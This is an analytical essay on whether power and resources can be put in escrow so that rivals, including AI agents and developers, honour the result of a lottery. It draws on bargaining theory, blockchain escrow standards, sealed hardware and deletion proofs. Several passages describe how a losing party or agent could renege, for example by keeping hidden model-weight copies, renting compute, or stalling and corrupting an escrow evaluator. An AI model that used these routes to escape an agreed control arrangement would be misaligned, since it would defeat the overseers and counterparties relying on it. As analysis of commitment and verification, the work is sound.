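# Can control over power and resources be put in escrow?

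## What is escrow, and why would a lottery between rivals need it?

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it once an agreed condition is met. Buyers and sellers who do not trust each other use it for money. Rivals who both want something they cannot share, such as a throne or a holy site, could draw lots for it. This would cost almost nothing and avoid the deaths and expense of a fight, but the loser could still fight. The idea of putting power or resources in escrow is that a third party would hold the prize until the result is known, so the loser would have less chance to seize it. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about why rivals so seldom settle disputes by lot, and artificial intelligence researchers have proposed coin tosses between software agents for about as long.

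### Escrow in an ordinary sale

Two strangers in different cities agree on the sale of a used car. The buyer does not want to pay before the car arrives, and the seller does not want to ship it before being paid. So the buyer (the depositor) pays an escrow company (the holder), which pays the seller if the car arrives as described (the release condition). If the deadline passes without a car, the company returns the money to the buyer. The arrangement depends on a court, which is easy to overlook because it rarely has to act. If the company keeps the money, or the buyer falsely denies that the car came, the injured party can sue, and the court can take the money from whoever has it.

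AI agents, programs that act and spend on someone's behalf, already trade through escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) is an empirical study of one such market. The client pays into a shared escrow account, the agent does the work, and the work is evaluated. The agent then receives the budget minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If the job fails or expires, the client gets a refund. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes what happens when the hold on the money and the hold on the goods end at different times. Either the buyer's money stays locked after the seller has given the slot away, or the seller keeps a slot for a buyer whose money has been returned.

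Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the designers of these systems have had to find a way to enforce agreements without a court. *The Agent Economy* (2026) uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the funds and pays them out when preset conditions are met. The program serves as the written agreement, the escrow holder and the judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes the conditions stricter by requiring the agent to supply a formal proof that it has finished the job. Payment then follows without the client's approval, so the client cannot withhold it and the agent cannot collect early. Both sides must still trust a third party to run the proof checker, and the scheme cannot fix a contract whose terms were wrong.

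For a draw between rivals, the release condition could hardly be simpler, since both can see who won. Everything difficult lies in the deposit.

### Stakes that rivals cannot share

The stake is whatever the rivals are contesting. An indivisible stake is one that loses its value, or cannot exist, when they split it. The usual example between states is a crown, which two claimants cannot divide. A quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Examples between AI agents are more speculative. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists things that advanced systems might bargain over, including shares of compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run) and the model spec (the document that sets out how a model should behave) for a successor that the two train together. Compute is easy to divide, and much of a model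 spec can be divided clause by clause. But if the two sides disagree about whose instructions the successor should obey when their instructions conflict, only one side can be given priority.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues, with qualifications, that a stake that can't be divided can make fighting rational. War causes losses, so there should be a deal that both sides prefer to it. Suppose two players are bargaining over 100 dollars, and either can start a fight that costs each of them 20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30, and there are many such splits. Now suppose the 100 dollars can't be divided. Any deal must then give one player everything and the other nothing, and the player who would get nothing prefers to fight, which is worth 30.

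So Fearon counted indivisibility as a third possible cause of war between rational states, next to private information (each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to misstate) and commitment problems (a deal good for both fails because one side would later gain by breaking it). He found the third cause much less convincing than the other two, because the player who takes the 100 dollars can pay 40 to the other player. States have often done something similar. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also link one dispute to another, take turns, or leave the outcome to chance. Mafia bosses, in Fearon's example, apparently avoided damaging internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Where states fail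 to find such compromises, he looked for the reason mostly in domestic politics. Alternating kings of Spain, for example, would have offended so many conventions that no government could have won support for it at home.

### Powell's lottery

Fearon mentions random allocation only in passing, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, made it central to his argument that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

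Suppose states A and B contest a territory that they cannot divide, and its whole value is 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1−p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. A's expected payoff from war is then p(1−d), and B's is (1−p)(1−d). War is therefore a lottery for the territory that destroys part of the prize. If the two states instead agree to hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, their expected payoffs are p and 1−p. Compared with war, A gains pd and B gains (1−p)d, and these gains add up to d, the value that the war would have destroyed.

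With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.56 to A and 0.24 to B, while a draw with odds that match p is worth 0.7 and 0.3. The odds do not have to match p exactly. A accepts any draw that gives it a better chance than 0.56, and B accepts any draw that leaves A's chance below 0.76, so there is a band of acceptable odds whose width is d. A would refuse a fair coin, which gives it only 0.5. Yet the early proposals for software agents used one. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), two agents with incompatible goals toss a coin to decide whose goal is carried out, and the rule for setting the coin's weights, which maximises the product of the agents' expected utilities, always gives fifty-fifty. Strength does not affect those odds because the agents have no option to fight, and if they cannot agree on a coin, the world stays as it was. Armed rivals can fight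 instead, so the odds of their draw have to take strength into account.

Powell's argument extends beyond the toy example to any bargaining game, however complicated, that ends with each side winning with some probability and some of the value lost. A lottery with the same probabilities that destroys none of the value is better for both sides, even if their leaders enjoy risk, because the odds are the same.

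A lottery works only if both sides agree about the odds. Powell assumes complete information. Without it, each player in Fearon's 100-dollar game could be certain of victory, in which case each would value the fight at 80 dollars and no draw could satisfy both. Escrow does not resolve that disagreement. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), an essay on conflict between highly capable AI systems, sketches a way around it. One side reveals its true strength, the other promises not to exploit what it learns, and the two then draw at the right odds. That promise is also a commitment, so the proposal assumes that the parties can already bind themselves.

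Powell concludes that there is always an agreement both sides prefer to war, whether or not the stake can be divided, but that they may be unable to commit to it. Later work has mostly agreed. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) assumes that a weighted coin flip would settle an indivisible dispute if the parties could be trusted to honour the result. Powell was slightly more cautious in a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, where he wrote that indivisibilities are "probably best seen" as a kind of commitment problem.

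Scholars who study actual territorial disputes have been less willing to give up the idea of indivisibility. Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over sacred places, holds that believers often see such places as inherently indivisible, which hinders settlements, and that other territory can also come to look indivisible as a dispute drags on. Monica Toft uses the indivisibility of territory to explain ethnic violence. Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues with Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir in mind that indivisibility depends on how the parties justify their claims during negotiations. Some justifications let each side recognise the other's claim, while others lock both into positions they cannot leave. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* uses cognitive and evolutionary research on religion to reach a more hopeful view of the same disputes.

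None of this refutes Powell, whose claim is about whether a better deal exists, and who grants that states may bargain harder over some things than others. But it does make rivals less willing to hold a draw in the first place. A government that has told its public for decades that a city is theirs by divine right will have trouble agreeing to a coin toss for it, whatever the expected payoffs. Clifton and colleagues list "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a cause of conflict, separate from the inability to commit. Escrow can't help rivals who refuse to draw at all. It can only help those who would accept a draw if they believed the loser would honour it.

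### Why the loser reneges

Suppose the rivals have held the draw and one of them has lost. To renege is to refuse the result and fight or grab instead. Write V for the value of the stake, q for the loser's chance of winning a fight now, and c for what the fight would cost it. If the loser abides by the result it gets 0. If it fights it can expect qV − c. So it fights whenever

qV > c.

In Fearon's 100-dollar game, the loser of a fair coin toss gets 0 by accepting the result and can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so the loser fights. Fighting was worth the same 30 before the toss, because the draw changed who is entitled to the money but not how strong either side is. A side needs to offer a draw only when its rival is strong enough to gain from fighting, since it could just take the stake from a weaker one. But a rival that strong is also strong enough to reject the result. Both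 sides can work this out in advance, so they expect a fight whatever the coin shows, and the draw is worth 30 to each of them instead of 50.

A lottery is even harder to sustain in Powell's version, where the only loss from fighting is the fraction d of the stake that it destroys. If B loses the lottery, it can still expect (1−p)(1−d) from war, which is above zero if B has any chance of victory, so B always reneges. Fearon's set-up includes a separate loss from fighting, c, which makes it possible for the loser not to fight. This term can also include damage to reputation and the value of future dealings. Construction contracts keep coming, and a Mafia family that fights over one risks its share of the rest, which may be why those lotteries held.

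The condition can also understate the loser's temptation to fight. In Spaniel and his co-authors' model, an impatient state may fight even when it is certain to be defeated, because it enjoys its share of the disputed good until the war ends. They point to the Tamil Tigers, who governed their own territory, with courts and a bank, for more than two decades before losing the Sri Lankan civil war. If the loser of a draw already controls the stake, fighting gives it all of V for as long as it can hold out, plus whatever chance it has of winning.

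Powell uses a contract dispute as a comparison. Two firms facing an expensive lawsuit will both prefer binding arbitration if their chances of winning are about the same as in court. But if the losing firm can ignore the ruling and sue anyway, arbitration only adds a stage to the lawsuit. Arbitration works between firms because a court will enforce the award, and states have no such court. Clifton and colleagues make the same point with an example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. Without some commitment already in place, the loser has no reason to concede.

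### Depositing the stake, or depositing a bond

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among AI systems and people, divides devices that hold people to their word into hard ones, which remove an option, as burning one's boats removes the option of retreat, and soft ones, which leave the option open but attach a penalty to it. Escrow can serve as either, depending on what is put into it.

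The rivals can deposit the stake itself. Before the draw, whoever has it gives it to the holder, who then passes it to the winner. The loser can no longer keep the stake by refusing to hand it over, and would have to take it by force from the holder or the winner. If the stake was part of the loser's strength, q falls as well. The deposit does not reduce the loser's residual capacity, which is everything it can still use to renege once the winner has the stake.

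Or the parties can leave the stake where it is and deposit something else as a bond, which a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Each party then has more to lose by reneging. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes a bond of this kind, in which the United States would hand funds or chips to a third party and lose them if it broke a promise not to threaten other nations' survival. The holder has to be trustworthy only with the bond, which may be no more than money.

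Holding the stake is a much stranger job when the stake is an arsenal, a power grid or a data centre full of AI chips. Holding the price of a car doesn't make an escrow company harder to sue, but holding an arsenal would. The winner who collects the arsenal also becomes harder to sue, because stakes of this kind, which Fearon went on to model, make their owner stronger in the next dispute. A smart contract can't replace the holder. It can hold digital money because that money is an entry in a ledger the program controls, but a warhead sits in a building and somebody has the keys. In practice, the holder now owns what the rivals were prepared to fight over, and neither rival can take the holder to court.

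## Which stakes can be handed over, and which stay with their owner?

The price of a used car is easy to put in escrow because the buyer no longer has the money once the escrow company holds it. Rivals who contest an arsenal or an AI model can't assume that a deposit leaves the owner without the capability. A general who hands over a missile may have another one hidden, and a laboratory that hands over a copy of its model still has the model.

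### Six tests for a deposit

A deposit only helps if the stake leaves the depositor. Banknotes meet this condition, but knowledge doesn't, because people still have it after they share it. The other side must also be able to check that the depositor has kept none of the stake back. They can do this for land by using a register that lists every parcel in a district, but nobody has a similar list of every rifle.

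A stake in escrow should be something the holder would gain little by using, since a lawsuit could not restrain a holder that had just acquired an army. The stake should also keep its value while in escrow, and AI chips do not keep theirs well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of ways to monitor and restrict AI chips, reports that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a batch of chips big enough for one leading training run when it enters escrow will be big enough for about a quarter of one a year later.

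After the draw, the holder must be able to release the stake against the loser's will, without needing the loser's signature or engineers. The loser must also be unable to replace what it gave up soon afterwards. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) collects cases in which states gave up sources of strength, some for much longer than others. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to pull back ten kilometres along the whole German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order. Carrying out the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 meant destroying 15 finished ships and 11 unfinished ones. Replacing that strength would have taken years of shipbuilding and long training for the crews.

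Eight kinds of stake do roughly as follows in typical cases.

| Stake | Leaves the depositor? | Can others check that it is complete? | Does the holder gain little by using it? | Keeps its value? | Can the holder release it against the loser's will? | Slow to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and tokens | Yes | The sum, yes; hidden savings, no | No, unless a court or a program restrains the holder | Mostly | Yes | No, if the depositor can earn or borrow |
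| Votes and legal titles | Yes, once the register changes | Yes | No, unless a deed limits how the holder votes | Yes | Yes, while officials follow the register | Yes |
| Passwords and signing keys | Only after a change of password or a move to a new key | Yes, after that change | No, unless sealed hardware hides them from the holder | Yes, while the service runs | Yes | Usually; a new account lacks the old one's powers |
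| Territory and infrastructure | Yes, if the depositor's people withdraw | Yes, by inspection | No | Yes, with upkeep | Only if the loser can't march back in | Yes |
| Weapons | Yes | No, because of hidden stocks | Only if it lacks trained crews | Mostly, with upkeep | Only if the loser can't storm the store | Warships, yes; rifles, no |
| Compute | Owned chips, yes | Large sites, yes; small or rented ones, hardly | No | No | Chips moved elsewhere, yes; a data centre on the loser's land, doubtful | Owned chips, yes; rented capacity, no |
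| Model weights | No, a copy stays behind | No | No, unless they are encrypted | No, newer models overtake them | Yes, the holder can pass on its copy | Depends on the cost of retraining |
| Skill and organisation | No | No | Nobody can hold it | Fades without practice | No | It never left |

Almost every stake does badly on the tests of what the holder gains, because a source of power is useful to whoever has it. The stakes differ much more on the other tests. Votes pass nearly all of them, while skill fails nearly all of them. The difference depends on where the control comes from rather than how much it is worth, since a vote can be worth as much as any skill.

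### Control that exists because others recognise it

A shareholder controls a company through votes, which the company counts according to its share register. If the registrar enters another name, control moves to that person, even if the old owner still has a paper certificate. Bank balances, deeds, passwords and crypto tokens work the same way, because a person or a machine consults a record and acts on it. Another kind of control is physical capacity. Whoever is holding a rifle can fire it, no matter whose name is in the register, and whoever is at the controls of a power station can run it. Transferring physical capacity requires moving the thing itself or the people around it.

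Shareholders have long been able to put votes in escrow through a voting trust. They transfer the legal title to their shares to a trustee, who votes the shares as the trust deed directs, while the shareholders still receive the dividends. Two founders who each want to run the same company could put their shares into such a trust, draw lots, and have the trustee vote both blocks for the winner. The loser couldn't outvote the winner afterwards, and hiding a few shares wouldn't help, since the company counts only the votes in its register. But the trust covers only the company's votes, so the loser could still leave and take the best engineers to a new firm.

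Recognition is useful only while other people are willing to keep giving it. A crown is a title, so a chancellor could record the winner of a draw for it in an afternoon. But if the army prefers the loser, the record won't protect the winner, because the soldiers who were supposed to enforce it have physical capacity of their own and can use it for the loser. Votes in a company are safer because the founders don't command the police who would enforce the result.

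Recognised control is at its purest in a computer game. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents cross a small board on which every move used up a chip of the square's colour. Each agent had plenty of chips in one colour and needed the other agent's chips to cross some of the squares. In one version, an agent could promise chips for its partner's later moves and then not hand them over. In another, the agents negotiated a contract that a judge model turned into code, and when a player reached a square named in the contract, the game transferred the chip automatically. An agent that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. These contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. An agent in that game can't refuse to hand over a chip, because the chip is only an entry in the game's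 inventory, which the game can change.

### Escrow for AI agents in 2026

Blockchain escrow has the same advantage with tokens. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed Ethereum standard for such escrow, dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. The client names an evaluator when it creates the job. Once the provider has submitted the work, only the evaluator can release or refund the payment, so the client can't take the money back on its own.

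Two rivals could use this for a draw. Each would lock up its tokens, and the program would pay the winner. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model, or another smart contract that runs any check its author likes, and reading the result of a lottery is an easy check.

The deadline rule would have to change, though. When nobody decides in time, the money goes back to whoever deposited it. This is sensible for a client who is still waiting for work, but after a draw it gives the loser a reason to stall. The loser could do this without corrupting the evaluator, for instance by attacking its servers so that it can't act before the deadline. The client may also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Crapis and colleagues exempt refunds from hooks so that a faulty or malicious hook can't trap a client's money. In a draw, a depositor could choose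 a hook that blocks every payout, wait for the deadline and collect the refund. The other side would have to read the hook's code before agreeing.

An example in the standard shows another limit. A client wants an agent to convert one token into another, which the agent can't do without holding the capital. So the contract holds the client's fee in escrow but passes the capital straight to the agent, and if the job expires, the client gets back only the fee. An asset that somebody has to use in the meantime isn't in escrow while they use it. Rivals contesting a power grid would have the same problem, because the grid has to keep running during the draw.

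Most of the published worry about these systems concerns the evaluator. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of the agent economy, point out that an escrow contract can work perfectly and still pay for bad work if the evaluator approved it on thin evidence. They examined 12 systems and standards for a guarantee that limits how often bad work gets through. Seven provided it only under extra assumptions, and five did not provide it at all. They also fault ERC-8183 because an honest provider has no other way to get paid within a set time if the evaluator refuses to approve good work. A separate survey of security in agent commerce, also called *SoK* (2026), lists ways to corrupt the evaluator. A provider can bribe it, secretly run it, flood the pool of candidates with fake identities, or get a malicious evaluator chosen by acting just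 before the transaction that assigns one.

Nobody has to judge the quality of a coin toss, but if the toss happens outside the blockchain, somebody must report the result to the contract, and bribing that person would be as worthwhile as bribing an evaluator.

Rivals might want to choose the reporter by its track record on ERC-8004, a public Ethereum registry where agents list themselves and clients leave ratings. But a good rating there is poor evidence that an agent will report a draw honestly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3 to 15 per cent of the agents, depending on the chain, had a valid file with at least one working service. Building or wrecking a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. Between 59 and 91 per cent of the reviewers behaved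 like coordinated fakes.

Payments between agents are also small. Hodge, in *Who's actually paying?*, counts 198.9 million payments since May 2025 over x402, the most widely adopted of four new standards for agent payments. They total about 52.7 million dollars, or about 26 cents each. x402 is also a way of paying rather than an escrow service. Nobody has much reason to attack an arrangement over 26 cents, so x402's record is little evidence of what would happen if the winner stood to collect a data centre.

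Rivals could put the deed to a data centre into a smart contract, but the data centre's guards would still decide whether to let the winner in.

### Sealing an account in hardware

An AI agent needs logins to do much more than talk. With a bank account, a mailbox and a cloud account, it can hire people and rent machines. Passwords are defective deposits because the depositor still remembers them, though logins should otherwise be good deposits because they are recognised control.

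Changing the password solves this, provided that nobody learns the new one before the draw. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes the hardware that makes this possible. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter, and which can prove to outsiders exactly which program is running inside. Both rivals could check the program's code before the depositor gave it the old password. The program would then log in, replace the recovery address and phone number, and generate a new password, so the one the depositor remembers would no longer work. After the draw, it would give the new password to the winner.

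A blockchain signing key usually needs one more step, because nobody can change which key controls an existing address. The depositor has to move the assets to a new address whose key the sealed program generated and has never revealed.

The company that runs the account can undo all of this. If the loser persuades the bank that a thief has taken over the account, the bank will restore it, so the bank has to be a party to the arrangement. The sealing isn't perfect either, and Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that extract secrets by watching a processor's timing or memory use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on how countries could check one another's claims about AI, predicts that such chips won't keep their secrets from every state. That may be good enough for two companies, but two great powers would each have to assume that the other can extract the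 secrets.

### Copies stay behind

Changing a password makes any copy of the old one useless, because a password only gives access to a particular system. Copied model weights can't be disabled this way because they are the numbers that make up the model, and the loser can run a copy as well as the winner can. For this reason, the UN Scientific Advisory Board classes compute separately from data and algorithms. People can withhold chips from one another, but they can easily copy and share data and algorithms.

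A copy of a model's weights is also easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. To give up control of the weights through escrow, the depositor would have to give the holder a copy and then prove that it had kept no others.

#### Proofs of secure erasure

Cryptographers can prove something close to this for a single device. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik set out to remove malicious software remotely from cheap sensors and controllers. Earlier methods tried to detect the malicious code, but attackers had found ways to get around them. Perito and Tsudik instead overwrite all of the device's writable memory. If the device has n bits of it, the verifier sends n random bits, which the device stores and sends back once it has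 received them all.

The random bits fill all n bits of the device's memory, so if it secretly keeps k bits of old data, it can store only n − k of the random bits and must guess the rest. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2^k, or about 1 in 10^30 for 100 bits. The device must receive all the random bits before it returns any, because otherwise it could send each one back on arrival without storing it. The proof holds regardless of the attacker's computing power. The procedure is slow because the whole memory's worth of data has to travel in both directions, but the device can return a short summary of the random data instead if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee.

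The proof also assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that the attacker hasn't altered the hardware, and that the device doesn't communicate with anyone else during the test, since a helper could store the random bits for it. Later designs time each reply, so that a distant helper would answer too late. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software check can work against someone who can modify the hardware, for instance by soldering in more memory. The field hasn't moved far from small devices. In 2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* still assumed that the device under test had limited computing resources, and observed that nobody had compared the existing protocols in the same experimental setting.

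Even if engineers solved all of this for a data centre, and the verifier filled every disk in the building with random data, the test would show only that no copy of the weights remains there. A copy could still exist on a drive that somebody carried out the year before.

#### Certified deletion

Quantum physics offers something stronger, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) starts with the example of a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe without the key and he returns it unopened, she knows that he will never read what is inside, even if he gets the key later. With an ordinary encrypted file, Bob can return the file but keep a copy to decrypt if he gets the key.

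In their scheme, Alice writes random bits into single particles. She writes each bit in one of two ways, upright or diagonal, and only she knows which particles carry which kind. The upright bits generate a mask that hides her message. Reading a particle diagonally destroys an upright bit, and reading it upright destroys a diagonal one. To delete the message, Bob reads every particle diagonally and sends the results to Alice, who compares them with the diagonal bits she wrote. If they match, Bob has almost certainly destroyed the upright bits too, because he couldn't tell which particles to spare. Alice can then publish the key without revealing the message to him.

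Broadbent and Islam suggest using this for a loan. Alice borrows money from Bob and sends him an encrypted cheque for the full amount plus 15 per cent. Her computer will send him the key on a fixed date. If Bob wants his money back sooner, he sends her the proof that he has deleted the cheque. The arrangement works because Bob has never been able to read the cheque. If he had the key and the particles at the same time, he could read the message and still produce a valid proof of deletion.

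A laboratory that deposits its own model is in the position of Alice, who wrote the message and will still know it whatever Bob proves. Certified deletion therefore can't protect against the depositor. It could protect against the holder, who would keep the encrypted weights during the draw and afterwards prove that it had given up any chance of reading them. Both rivals would want to check that proof, but in the original scheme only the sender can. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) addresses proofs that anyone can check, and extends the method to public-key encryption and to senders without quantum equipment. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes further work in which a deleted message stays secret even from someone who later has unlimited computing power.

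Sealed processors can also make an AI agent forget what it has learned, under the same condition. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but the seller fears the buyer will look and then leave without paying. If the buyer's AI agent inspects the secret inside sealed hardware, the hardware can delete what the agent learned when there is no sale. This works only if the agent never saw the secret anywhere else.

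#### Splitting the key

The rivals could also encrypt the weights and split the key, so that no single party can use it. Suppose the key is the number 7 on a clock face. One party gets a random number, say 10, and the other gets 9, because 10 plus 9 is 19, which is 7 on a twelve-hour clock. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number. The key can also be split into three shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. If each rival has one share and a neutral party has the third, the winner and the neutral party can unlock the weights without the loser's consent. The loser and the neutral party can also unlock them without the winner's consent, so the neutral party still has to be honest.

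Splitting the decryption key among several holders guards against any one of them running the model alone. It does not guard against someone who had the weights before they were encrypted and may still have a copy.

All of these methods limit what people can do with information only from some moment onwards, and the depositor had the information before then and could have kept a copy. Two AI developers could avoid this problem by training a successor together on machines that neither controls alone, with the weights encrypted under a split key from the first day of training. Neither would have an earlier copy, so a draw for that model could work much like a draw for a painting, which makes a jointly built model a far better stake than one that either side already has.

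Even a laboratory that has lost every copy of its model could train another, because it still has the data, the code and the people who built it. How long losing the deposit sets the laboratory back depends on what retraining costs. Ansari counts better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with less compute, among the main threats to any control that works through chips.

### Skill stays with the people who have it

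Lending raises a version of this problem. In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore (1991) consider an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money for a project that only the entrepreneur can run well. The entrepreneur can pledge the machines but can't make a binding promise not to quit. If the entrepreneur quits, the investor can at most take the machines, which are worth less without the person who knows how to use them.

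In their example, an entrepreneur's project earns 10 in each period, and the machines are worth nothing to anyone else. The entrepreneur can credibly promise the investor 8 out of the first 10, because the investor can seize the whole 10 if the payment doesn't come. But the entrepreneur can't credibly promise another 8 in the second period. When that period begins, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit, which would leave the investor with useless machines, so the two renegotiate and each gets 5. Some good projects never find an investor for this reason.

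The same would happen in a draw for a laboratory. The holder can release the buildings and the chips to the winner, but the researchers decide for themselves whether to keep working there. If they stay loyal to the loser, the winner gets less than the rivals were contesting and the loser keeps more than it was supposed to.

Chadefaux raises the same difficulty for states. Resolve, training, morale, knowledge and experience all add to military strength, and a state typically can't give them up or transfer them. If they mattered enough, no transfer of territory or ships could make a state as weak as an agreement required. He replies that they matter mostly in combination with material things. Resolve alone doesn't win a war, though it makes every tank count for more. Luxembourg, for all its technology, will never rival Russia. In a footnote he suggests how one might write this down:

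strength = M^a × I^(1−a)

M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and a for the weight given to M. Because the two terms are multiplied, a state with M = 0 has no strength, however skilled its officers are. A state can therefore reach any lower level of strength by giving up enough of M, without changing I.

The reply depends on the multiplication. If strength were a sum, a state that gave up all its weapons would keep the strength that came from its skill. Multiplication seems to describe war between armies better, since skilled officers can't take a city without an army. But the formula also implies that the deposit must be nearly complete, which Chadefaux doesn't discuss. A side that keeps back a share s of its material keeps s^a of its strength. With a = 0.5, hiding 1 per cent of the material preserves 10 per cent of the strength. With a = 0.2, where skill matters more,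 hiding the same 1 per cent preserves about 40 per cent. The more a side's power rests on skill, the more thoroughly somebody has to check that its deposit is complete. Chadefaux offers the formula as an illustration and doesn't estimate a, so nobody knows which of these values is closer to the truth for any real rival.

### When the material can be rented

For AI agents, the immaterial side (I) is software. People can't give up their skill or transfer it. An AI developer can transfer a model's skill to the winner by copying the weights, but it can't show that it has kept no copy. After the handover both sides have I in full, so the outcome depends entirely on M.

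Chadefaux's states own their material and need years to replace it, whereas an agent can rent replacements. Suppose the loser deposits all its chips and then rents a tenth as much computing power from a cloud company. With a = 0.5, it regains about 32 per cent of its old strength, the same as if it had hidden a tenth of its chips, but an inspector would find the deposit complete. Hart and Moore's result has the same weakness. They assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the machines, so an entrepreneur who could rent others by the hour would have less to fear from losing them.

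Renting compute is hard to prevent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can turn to data centres in other jurisdictions, and Ansari notes that a customer refused by one cloud company can spread the work over several others. Each company's records cover only its own machines. Software that detects AI training from a machine's power use and network traffic has been right 95 per cent of the time, but that was with cooperative customers, and its accuracy falls when someone splits the training among several companies. AI agents can already pay for compute themselves. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the small payments that programs make to one another often buy a small amount of compute, usually for well under a dollar.

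A slice of compute that costs under a dollar won't train a leading model, so whether Chadefaux's reply applies to AI depends on what the loser needs the hardware for. If the loser can overturn the draw only by training a more powerful model, it needs a very large number of chips running for a long time. Few companies have that many, and the site's electricity use is hard to hide. M is then scarce and visible, much as battleships were, and handing it over weakens the loser until it can build or find more. But the loser may only need to run a model it already has, for instance to break into the winner's systems and take the stake back. Rented machines might be enough for that, and the loser could have them on the day of the draw, so depositing its chips would hardly weaken it.

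An agent can't rent hardware without paying. Money and accounts are recognised control, which makes them much better deposits than weights or skill. An agent that has handed over its funds, cloud logins and signing keys along with its chips has no hardware and no way to rent any, however capable it is. It would have to earn or steal the money first, or find an ally who would pay.

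## How much must the loser have given up before it accepts the result?

The loser of a draw doesn't have to be helpless before it accepts the result. It only has to expect no more from fighting than the fight would cost, so that qV is at most c. A deposit lowers q, the loser's chance of winning, but how far q falls depends on the loser's residual capacity, which has five parts:

- what it never deposited, such as skill
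- what it hid
- what it can rebuild, and how soon
- what its allies would lend it
- its power to spoil the stake without winning it

### From strength to odds

A contest function is a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. Economists use such formulas for lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and sport as well as war. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If L is the loser's strength and W is the winner's, then

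q = L^m / (L^m + W^m)

With m = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. A larger m favours the stronger side more, and if m is enormous, the stronger side always wins. If m is close to zero, each side has about an even chance, regardless of strength.

Under Tullock's formula, a side with no strength at all is certain to lose to an opponent with any. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic, because even an unopposed victor has trouble finding and carrying off everything it has won. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio:

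q = 1 / (1 + e^(k(W − L)))

In the difference formula, k sets how much each unit of difference counts, and a side with nothing left still has some chance of winning. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to work best on a uniform battlefield where both sides know everything, and the difference formula where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both formulas from simple assumptions. The main one is that the odds in a fight between two sides depend only on their own strengths. Tullock's formula follows if multiplying both strengths by the same number doesn't change the odds, so that 20 against 10 has the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer's follows if adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change the odds, so that 20 against 10 has the same odds as 1,010 against 1,000.

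### An illustration with two agents

The numbers here are illustrative. Two agents each have 100 units of strength, the stake is worth V = 100, and a fight costs c = 15. The loser therefore fights if q, its chance of winning, is above 0.15. Each agent's chance equals its share of the units in the fight, except in the last row of the table.

| What happens before the fight | Loser's units | Winner's units | q | Loser's gain from fighting |
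|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 35 |
| Both deposit 50, winner collects | 50 | 150 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Both deposit 70, winner collects | 30 | 170 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both deposit 80, winner collects | 20 | 180 | 0.10 | −5 |
| The same, but the loser hid another 15 | 35 | 180 | 0.163 | 1.3 |
| Both destroy 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 35 |
| Both deposit 50, strength counts squared | 50 | 150 | 0.10 | −5 |

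If both sides deposit a share s and the winner collects everything deposited, the loser keeps 100(1 − s) of the 200 units, so q = (1 − s)/2. The loser accepts the result only if s is at least 0.7. In general, the smallest sufficient deposit is 1 − 2c/V. Doubling the cost of fighting to 30, for instance with a bond, would lower it to 0.4.

The required deposit rises with the value of the stake, V. With V = 150, the agents would have to deposit 80 per cent. When the deposits are themselves a source of power, a loser that fought and won would gain the pooled deposits as well as the original stake. The example keeps V at 100, so it probably understates the deposit needed in this case.

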